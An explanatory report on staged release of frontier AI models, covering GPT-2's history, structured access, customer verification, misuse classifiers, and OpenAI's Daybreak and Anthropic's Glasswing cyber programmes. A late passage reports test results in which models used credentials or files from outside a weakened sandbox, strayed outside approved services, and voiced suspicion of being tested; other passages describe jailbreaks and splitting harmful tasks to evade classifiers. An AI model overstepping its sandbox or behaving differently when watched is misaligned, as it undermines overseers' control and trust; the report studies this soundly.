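# Staged release of AI models: customer checks, misuse classifiers and contracts

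## What controlled release means and where it came from

Staged release means making an AI model available in steps, each of which adds users, adds abilities or loosens restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of highly capable models increasingly release them this way. They check who their customers are, run software to detect signs of misuse, and write limits on use into their contracts. Most of this depends on the developer keeping the model on its own servers and letting people use it remotely, which researchers call structured access.

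These measures exist largely because the wording of a request often does not reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announces a programme for security professionals, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer who wants to repair the code would type this, but so would an attacker who has copied someone else's code and is looking for a way in. A request that is equally useful to defenders and attackers is called dual-use.

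Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A safeguard that reads only the text can't determine whether the user is legitimate, so it will refuse some legitimate users (a false positive) and answer some dangerous ones. Reading the whole conversation is of limited help, because the user can invent an employer or a research project. Attackers can also split a plainly harmful task into ordinary questions that each look innocent. Wybitul proposes using evidence about the user that is hard to fake, such as an identity check or a biosafety certificate. The paper doesn't test this proposal experimentally, so "Will Solve" in its title is too strong. The diagnosis still seems right, because better analysis of the text can't recover facts about the user that the text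 doesn't contain.

### What the developer keeps at each step

A model is stored as a file of weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. A developer can distribute the file, or keep it and host the model. People use a hosted model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests and receive answers.

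Several options lie between a model that only the developer's staff use and a file that anyone can download. They differ in how much the developer can still see, change and take back.

| Release option | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | All use, by its own staff | Everything | Everything, short of theft |
| Selected partners, through an interface | Requests, and which partner sent them | Model, safeguards, terms | Any partner's access |
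| Public interface | Requests, and the account behind them | Model, safeguards, terms | An account, an ability or the whole model |
| Download for approved recipients | Who received the file | Later versions only | Future downloads, but no existing copy |
| Open weights | Almost nothing | Later versions only | Nothing |

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the powers a developer keeps by hosting its model: monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, spotting unusual activity, investigating abuse, updating safeguards, cutting off a customer and discontinuing the model. The list slightly overstates the developer's control. A developer that sees every request still does not know what customers do with the answers, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that providers of closed models have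 only a narrow view of actual use. The developer also cannot recall an answer after sending it, and a customer who collects enough answers can train another model on them, a practice called distillation.

With open weights, the developer loses every power on that list over each downloaded copy. The copy runs on hardware the developer doesn't control, so the developer cannot switch it off. Filters on the developer's servers don't apply to it, and the downloader need not run any. Refusals trained into the model remain in the copy, but fine-tuning, which is further training on additional data, can remove them. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Only one person needs to do this and upload the result for everyone else to have access to it. If the developer later repairs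 a flaw, the repair helps only those who choose to install it.

Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional", since a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot close an open model. Their view carries some weight because Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework, has released large open models. They add that running and retraining the largest models takes so much hardware and skill that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Open weights also have considerable benefits for research, privacy and competition, so irreversibility does not settle whether to publish. It does give an unsure developer a reason to keep a model closed at first.

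Giving the model file only to approved recipients is a compromise that Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, considers technically unreliable, because recipients can share credentials or the file itself, though it still creates some barrier. A plan to host a model first and publish it later can also fail. Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted version in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

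### GPT-2 in four sizes

The best-known early attempt at staged release, OpenAI's GPT-2 in February 2019, did not involve a hosted product. GPT-2 could continue a piece of text with several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI was releasing a much smaller version and withholding the full model, the training data and the training code. The company feared that people would use the full model for misleading news, impersonation and spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure this was right. It conceded that other researchers could rebuild the model, but it hoped to keep their number small at first and gain time for a discussion about what AI researchers should publish.

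OpenAI released the rest over nine months. The versions had 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI staged the release because larger models wrote more coherently and so seemed easier to misuse, and because what it learned from a small model could guide the decision on the next. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the larger versions early, under a legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both.

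Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. OpenAI reported with the final release that the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, in order of size, and that the small final gain made it readier to publish the largest. Other findings were more worrying. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better.

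OpenAI found people discussing misuse on public forums, but no working code and no campaign. Solaiman and colleagues cited this, along with the beneficial uses they had seen, as grounds for publishing the full model. The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that staging works. The monitoring covered public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and skilled criminals are much harder to observe. Nine quiet months would be expected if the delay gave society time to prepare, but also if GPT-2 was never much use to spammers. There was no comparison that could distinguish between these explanations.

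The experiment revealed more about how long a delay can last. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model partly to show that it could be done. How long the delay could last therefore depended on other people's choices, which OpenAI could barely find out about, let alone control. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release mainly affects attackers with low or moderate skill. They recommended better methods for weighing benefits against harms, better communication between laboratories, and shared arrangements for outside risk research. Because negotiating a separate agreement with each partner had been laborious, they also suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them several models on the same terms.

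MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers considered withholding the model a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether withholding it was correct, but thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better and objected to the company hinting at danger without providing evidence. A Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), proposed that a neutral "staged release board", rather than developers, choose who received early access, so that auditors could report unflattering results without fear of losing it.

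### From publishing files to controlling access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points out that at each stage of GPT-2's release, OpenAI published another model file that it could no longer control. Holding back the larger models also limited harmless uses along with harmful ones, because the smaller models were worse at everything. Shevlane classes GPT-2's release as "selective disclosure" and argues that this approach doesn't suit this kind of technology. No amount of practical know-how enables only the good uses, because people either have too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it however they like. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model without the final piece of code that produces text, so users couldn't generate any replies unless they found substitute code online, which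 gave them the complete chatbot.

Shevlane's alternative was to let people use the tool without possessing the file. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, either through the software or through procedures such as vetting. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building a copy. OpenAI's API for GPT-3, which opened in 2020, was an early example. The company treated some applications, such as extracting keywords, as generally safe, prohibited others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. It could watch for violations, block the customers responsible, and change its rules later.

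An obvious objection to controlled release is that it concentrates power in companies with something to sell. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. Shevlane also argued that open release does not distribute power the way its defenders suppose, because it lets each person use a tool but gives them no say over how others use it. That point is fair, but it gives little reason to trust developers until outside rules exist, and those rules were only a suggestion when Shevlane wrote.

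A year later, Irene Solaiman published a gradient of release options. Solaiman had been first author of the GPT-2 report and had since moved to Hugging Face, whose platform distributes downloadable models. The gradient has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data and everything else. Models nearer the open end are easier for outsiders to study and audit but harder to control. Staged release is better understood as movement along the scale than as a level of its own, since GPT-2 began near the closed end and finished as a download. Solaiman also charted notable releases from 2018 to 2022. Openness was common until GPT-2, after which large companies increasingly closed their most powerful models. The chart does not show whether they did so out of caution or commercial interest, and Solaiman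 does not claim that it does.

Structured access has since become the usual way for OpenAI and Anthropic to offer their strongest models. Staging by customer and by ability has replaced staging by model size. OpenAI, for example, trained a "cyber-permissive" variant of GPT-5.4 for defensive security work. Trusted access programmes, which closely resemble the GPT-2 report's idea of vetting people once, give verified customers abilities or relaxed safeguards that the general public does not get. The idea of an independent board has made less progress. Toh and Jain, who want public bodies to administer tiers of access, write that developers in 2026 still set the tiers themselves.

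### The path of a request

To send the request about vulnerabilities to a hosted model today, a person first needs an account. For everyday use, an e-mail address and a means of payment may be enough. For riskier abilities, the developer may require a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a term from banking. This verifies who the customer is and, in stricter forms, what they do and why they need access. The result is linked to the account and determines which models the customer can use and which safeguards apply to the request.

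The customer has also accepted a contract, usually terms of service and a usage policy. This also applies to approved customers. OpenAI holds members of its trusted access programme to the same policies as everyone else, which prohibit stealing data and testing other people's systems without authorisation. A contract doesn't block requests, but it lets the developer cite a broken rule when it closes an account.

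A misuse classifier, which is a separate system, then scores the request for signs of prohibited use and often scores the answer as well. If the score is high enough, the developer's software can block the exchange, record it for review or send the request to a less capable model, known as a fallback. Classifiers have to be quick, so developers tend to make them weaker than the model they guard. Wybitul points out that attackers can exploit this difference in capability.

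If a request passes the classifier, the model may still decline it. This is called a trained refusal, because the developer builds it into the model's weights during training. The two safeguards can look alike to the user. In a demonstration with GPT-5.5, OpenAI asked for a working attack on a publicly documented software flaw. An ordinary user might be told that the system had flagged the chat and be invited to apply for verification, or the model might refuse to write the attack and offer a harmless version scanner instead. The difference matters when a developer relaxes its rules, because it can change a classifier's settings for one customer in moments but usually has to train another version of the model to change a trained refusal.

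Developers continue monitoring after the model has answered. They look across many requests, and sometimes many accounts, for patterns that no single message shows, such as a harmful task split into innocent-looking pieces. This requires keeping records, which some customers don't want. A bank that submits its own unreleased code for review, for example, has good reason to ask for zero data retention, under which the developer agrees not to store a customer's requests and answers. The classifier can still score each message as it passes, but nobody can later search a month of messages for patterns.

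## How a release is divided into stages

A developer that hosts its own model can stage three things: who gets the model, which version they get, and which safeguards are on while they use it. Most releases in 2026 combine these, but for each there is also an example that relies mostly on that one.

Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview by customer, and from April 2026 only about 50 organisations could use it. The company staged the November release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 by level of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two share one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. When Fable's classifiers block a request, a model from Anthropic's separate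 Opus line answers it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber is an example of staging by version. OpenAI made this permissive model by training its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to refuse fewer security requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* gives OpenAI's results on a set of sensitive requests, such as getting around a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, a trusted access tier that removes the screening software around the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Removing the screening made almost no difference because GPT-5.6 Sol's trained refusals remained. The requests were unusually sensitive, so the figures don't show how useful Daybreak Blue is for routine work such as reviewing code.

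A developer can also give more people access to a model by offering it through a product with limited uses. Help Net Security notes that business customers outside Anthropic's verification programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them.

### From a test result to a release

The decision about how to stage a release usually starts with a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do. The developer compares the result with a capability threshold it set beforehand. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer must add stronger safeguards. The developer then chooses a first group of users, gathers evidence from them and from further tests, and decides whether to admit more people or relax the rules.

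OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks that it first published in December 2023. The threshold definitions refer to exploits, which are working methods of attacking through a software flaw, and zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes OpenAI's December 2025 description of High cyber capability. A model qualifies if it can develop working zero-day exploits that attack well-defended systems remotely, or if it can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy cyber intrusions at companies or industrial sites.

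OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. A Critical model could therefore do a skilled intruder's work itself, whereas helping one can be enough for a High rating.

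For its High models, OpenAI combines trained refusals, misuse classifiers and later detection of abusive accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a Critical model needs stronger safeguards both before release and during development. This is because malicious users could direct the model at a target, and because the model could take unauthorised actions with no malicious user involved, which is a risk even if no customer ever uses it.

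OpenAI's model Astra went through the whole process in about four weeks. On 7 August the company announced that, based on preliminary evaluations, it could not rule out Critical capability. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the weights, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. In further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it assembled 20 that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process. In tests led by experts, it also built a complete attack on a hardened browser. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra Critical.

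OpenAI had meanwhile tested the new safeguards. In a set of jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one in twelve for other safeguards to catch. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September.

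A Critical rating therefore allows release, but only on a condition that leaves a lot to judgement. The definition puts no numbers on "many" systems or "hardened" targets, and OpenAI wrote it, ran most of the published tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough. In its favour, OpenAI imposed the stricter controls while the rating was still uncertain, which delayed a valuable product.

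Anthropic's announcements about Mythos Preview contain no cyber levels that correspond to High and Critical. The nearest equivalent is a condition for general release. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) says that Anthropic would first need "highly robust safeguards" against misuse of the model's cyber abilities, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them. Until it had them, only selected organisations would have access. This condition has a similar effect to OpenAI's threshold, but it is harder for an outsider to check because the announcement doesn't specify how robust the safeguards must be.

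### Anthropic: Glasswing, then Fable and Mythos

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

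On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations for Glasswing, from over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. They covered industries that the first group had largely missed, such as power, water and healthcare. Many were suppliers whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. On that estimate, the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing were at most a thousandth of those who would need the tools.

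The next step came on 9 June, when Anthropic published its system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a week after describing the necessary safeguards as not yet developed. The safeguards may have been nearly ready, or Anthropic may have settled for ones that also blocked a lot of harmless work. The later reductions in blocking fit the second explanation better but don't rule out the first. The US government ordered access to both models suspended that month, so Anthropic didn't fully control the timing of this stage.

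Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) dates the 5.2 versions to 9 November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are just as robust. Anthropic had also recently expanded the verification programmes through which organisations apply for Mythos. Over seven months, it went from withholding its strongest model from the public to offering everyone a restricted form of it.

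### OpenAI: a ladder of cyber models

At each step, OpenAI released a general model and gave vetted security workers less restricted access. *Path to Astra* dates OpenAI's first model treated as High in cybersecurity, GPT-5.3-Codex, to February 2026. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution.

By May OpenAI had organised access to GPT-5.5 into three levels, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils "Daybreak*. The default had standard safeguards, members of Trusted Access for Cyber got looser ones, and GPT-5.5-Cyber was a separate model for specialised work. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI let participating security vendors build the trusted access version into the services they sell, which extended it to their clients without requiring each one to join the programme.

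In August OpenAI reorganised the system, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for cybersecurity, for authorised work such as testing whether an exploit succeeds.

| Date in 2026 | Model | First terms of access | Cyber rating |
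|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | General model | High, as a precaution |
| Between February and May | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Permissive variant for defensive work | Not covered here |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Separate model, above the default and trusted access levels | Not covered here |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | High |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Selected Daybreak organisations, then paying users and developers | Critical |
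| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Critical |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Paying users and developers at launch | Critical |

Astra's release used all three kinds of staging. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of Daybreak organisations got the model first, and that paid ChatGPT users and developers would get it "in the coming days". Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explains that the general version helped with defensive tasks such as secure code review but blocked the creation of exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber abilities, which OpenAI planned to extend to Daybreak Blue later.

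GPT-6 Cyber began with a similarly small group. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to offer it to all approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks. On the day of the launch, OpenAI also opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to the whole tier, twelve weeks after that model's own launch. A developer seems more willing to widen access to a model once it has released a newer one. The older model is no less dangerous in itself, but it may now add less to what attackers can already get elsewhere.

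GPT-6.2 Astra reached the public faster than its predecessor. Selected organisations had access to the first Astra before the public did, but CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* reports that paying ChatGPT users and developers could use the new model at launch. OpenAI restricted some high-risk cyber requests in this public version and planned to support approved defenders later with access through Daybreak.

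This was not because the model had become easier to guard. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, which rates the model Critical in cybersecurity and reports that its resistance to jailbreaks had fallen in testing. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses. By November, then, a Critical rating determined what the public could do with a model but no longer delayed its public release.

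### Whether defenders gained a head start

The main argument for letting defenders in first is that they can find and repair flaws before attackers get a model of similar strength. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. If that is right, early access is only worth as much as defenders can repair in the time available. (How quickly open-weight models catch up is a question for the discussion of openness below.)

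Anthropic reported that Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly while scanning their own code. Partners worked with third parties to sort the results, but Anthropic didn't say in its June announcement how many of the flaws had been patched or independently confirmed.

Some partners gave their own figures. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that the internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, with fewer false alarms than human testers produce. Mozilla patched 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as a comparable scan with an earlier Claude model found. These figures are good evidence that early access helps organisations that own their code, have staff to fix it and can send updates to their users.

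Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. techAU's *Anthropic advises software developers to shorten patch cycles* (2026) reports that by 22 May the scan had covered more than 1,000 projects and flagged an estimated 23,019 flaws, including 6,202 of high or critical severity. Independent security firms checked some of these flaws. Of those they checked, they confirmed 90.6% as real and rated 62.4% as high or critical.

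Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has tracked Anthropic's public ledger of findings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in September. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by 2 November, with 217 marked as fixed, an increase of almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in two months.

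It is a mistake to compare these totals with the partners' 10,000 flaws, as some people do. The ledger's first total matches the open-source scan, so the 217 fixes don't measure how much Apple or Microsoft repaired.

Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a repair rate of about 0.6%, but this is also unfair to the maintainers, who cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) breaks down the 7,349 findings that the ledger lists individually:

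| Status on 2 November | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the roughly 5,080 valid findings they had received. Many of those reports were recent, but maintainers had fixed at most about a tenth even of the reports they already had in September.

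The true number of repairs is probably higher than the ledger's count. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, and Garrity found 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws that he could attribute to Anthropic, twice the number listed as fixed in the ledger. Garrity suggests that some of the duplicates may also be flaws that somebody else found and repaired first. That would be good for users, but it would weaken the case for a head start, because it would mean that other people were finding the same flaws without Anthropic's report.

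It is also unclear how reliable the unchecked findings are. By October Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand, which it blamed on a shortage of people to validate them. It then introduced a scanner that maintainers can request for their own projects, which leaves the checking to them. By early November the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 published reports. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. That is far below the 94.2% accuracy that Anthropic now claims in its ledger. One project is not a fair sample, and human reviewers had filtered the earlier findings but not these reports. Even so, the ledger's figure may not apply to maintainers who receive unfiltered reports.

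All this supports the objection that AI speeds up finding flaws but not fixing them. HotHardware reports that some open-source developers asked Anthropic to slow down its disclosures. In IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that critical infrastructure is especially hard to patch. She calls it an open question how much organisations with fewer resources will benefit.

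Anthropic accepts most of this. In its June announcement, it identifies verification, disclosure and patching as the bottleneck and promises to move its support towards them. Partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. Claude Security, running on a publicly available model, contributed to 2,100 patches in its first three weeks, according to HotHardware. That figure also suggests that much repair work doesn't need the restricted model.

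OpenAI makes a similar reply in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. It concedes that a report alone protects nobody, and relies on security firms that know their clients' systems to get fixes installed. With GPT-6 Cyber, it sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a report that all the flaws OpenAI highlighted were already patched. But ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) describes other fixes as still in progress, which is more plausible for several hundred changes to an operating system's core. A proposed patch saves the maintainer some work, but somebody still has to review it, test it and get users to install it.

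Firefox is probably the best case for the head start, but it also shows that a head start against one generation of models apparently has to be renewed for the next. A Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results on measures of bug discovery, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. Some of these may be in new code, but Mozilla is well staffed and had already been repairing its software with restricted models for months.

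Garrity, by contrast, questions whether the danger was as great as Anthropic implied. Of the 442 catalogued flaws he tracked, attackers had exploited only two. This could mean either that there was little danger or that the precautions worked, as with the quiet months after GPT-2.

Overall, I would put the benefit somewhere between the two companies' claims and Garrity's "staggering failure".

Staged release clearly helped companies that could repair and update their own software, but it has so far done much less for volunteer projects, which received thousands of reports and little extra capacity to deal with them.

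### What leads a developer to widen access

Anthropic justified the June expansion mainly by need. It chose organisations whose failure would hurt many people, and it expected rival models soon. It mentioned several weeks of work with its first partners, maintainers and the US government, but gave no figures on misuse of the model. It explained why more defenders should have access, but not how it knew that admitting them was safe.

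Later decisions came with more evidence about the safeguards. Anthropic reported fewer blocks on Fable 5.2 and claimed that protection had not weakened. OpenAI's early testing of GPT-6 Cyber included work by Dragos, an industrial security company. In a mock power plant, the model found two previously unknown flaws in software for managing the relays that protect electrical equipment. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI then refined the safeguards, which is the kind of change a small first stage is meant to allow.

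Both companies also measure whether a model stays within its limits. In OpenAI's tests without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided services outside the approved scope 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. However, the 5.2 models more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

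Neither *Path to Astra* nor *Expanding Project Glasswing* commits its company to widening access after a particular test result. OpenAI says it plans to keep adjusting its safeguards and expanding Daybreak, and Anthropic says it intends to add more organisations. OpenAI's thresholds require it to add protection when a model becomes more dangerous, but these announcements contain no rule for removing restrictions when the danger turns out to be smaller or the safeguards improve. Organisations still waiting for access have no published test result or date they could hold either company to.

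## How customers are verified

Customers who want a less restricted model have to apply for it, unless they belong to a small group that the developer has invited. The developer then needs to check whether the applicant is a real person or organisation, is the one using the account, is describing genuine work, and has permission for a particular use. Confirming one of these does little to confirm the others. A passport shows that the applicant is a real person, but not who is using the account a month later, what the applicant does for a living, or whether a server's owner has agreed to let them attack it.

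| What the developer needs to know | Evidence it can ask for | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the applicant real? | Government ID and a selfie; company registration or tax number | Real people can have bad intentions |
| Does the applicant control the account? | Physical security key, company sign-in, approved network addresses | The applicant may let someone else use it |
| Is the stated work genuine? | Professional certificates, past test reports, client references | An attacker can have the same skills and a real job |
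| Is this use authorised? | Permission from the system's owner; monitoring of requests | The developer rarely sees the permission |

### OpenAI's identity check for organisations

In April 2025 OpenAI began to verify organisations that wanted its most advanced models through the API. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* reports that someone originally had to submit a government-issued ID from a supported country, and that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it introduced the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. The 90-day limit slowed down any one person trying to open a series of accounts under different company names.

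OpenAI learned from this that a real person was using the account, but little about what the organisation did or who else was using its access. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, called the check a "baby step". She said criminals can take over a user's computer during login, and recommended monitoring each account for abnormal behaviour in addition to checking identity.

OpenAI has since made the rule stricter. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, by October 2026 a person could verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tried to verify more could lose access. OpenAI may also check the business itself. It asks for the legal name and address, sometimes with a tax number and proof that the applicant is authorised to act for the company, and can compare these with official records.

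### Daybreak Blue, step by step

Individuals who want Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's trusted access programme, go through a longer process, most of which concerns the account rather than the person.

The applicant must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. They must also turn on Advanced Account Security, which replaces the password with at least two stronger ways of signing in. One must be a physical security key, a small device holding a cryptographic secret that nobody can copy off it. A second can be a passkey, a similar secret stored on a phone or in a password manager. OpenAI also has the security key send signed information about its model, so that OpenAI can tell an approved key from an imitation.

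The applicant can verify their identity only after this. They then choose which key to use for Daybreak, and OpenAI reviews the application, which it can reject even if the applicant has completed every step. OpenAI says it considers identity, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

Existing individual users had until 1 October 2026 to meet the new security requirements. A user who later turns off Advanced Account Security or removes the only qualifying key can lose approval, and then has to verify their identity again and reapply. Advanced Account Security also disables recovery by e-mail, so an honest user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

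These checks give OpenAI strong evidence about who controls the account, fairly good evidence that the person is real, and much less evidence about their work. OpenAI may ask what the applicant does, but its published steps for individuals include no standard proof of this, such as a professional certificate or a reference.

### Organisations, Daybreak Red and GPT-6 Cyber

For organisations, an administrator must approve and submit the application. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the identity verification company Persona then carries out a "Know Your Business" check, the version of KYC for companies. OpenAI separately assesses whether the organisation is suitable and decides whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both. Reduced safeguards remain off until an administrator enables them for particular employees or projects. OpenAI therefore relies on the employer to choose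 the right people, whereas it checks people who apply as individuals itself.

Daybreak Red is for organisations only, although OpenAI acknowledges that some individuals have it as an exception. Access requires separate approval, and the organisation must enforce single sign-on, so employees log in through their employer's own system. When an employee leaves, the employer can end their access by closing one account.

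Organisations approved for Red need separate permission to use GPT-6 Cyber. By default, API requests to the model must also come from network addresses on an approved list, so stolen credentials alone aren't enough to gain access.

The address shows where a request comes from, but not which system the customer plans to test. To address that, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and its ban on unauthorised testing. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will closely monitor organisations in Daybreak Red. OpenAI's published instructions don't require customers to submit the system owner's permission before each test.

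### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme began more simply. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* was a single form for customers who thought that the safeguards were blocking legitimate security work. In October 2026 the company divided the programme into tiers. The middle one is for red teams, which attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions:

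| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Testing firms and in-house red teams | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids |
| Evidence of the work | A description | Accreditation, certificates, reports or a public record | Authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet |
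| Security controls that organisations attest | Multi-factor sign-in; new API keys every seven days | Also phishing-resistant sign-in, company devices, outbound network controls and background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, now taking longer | None |

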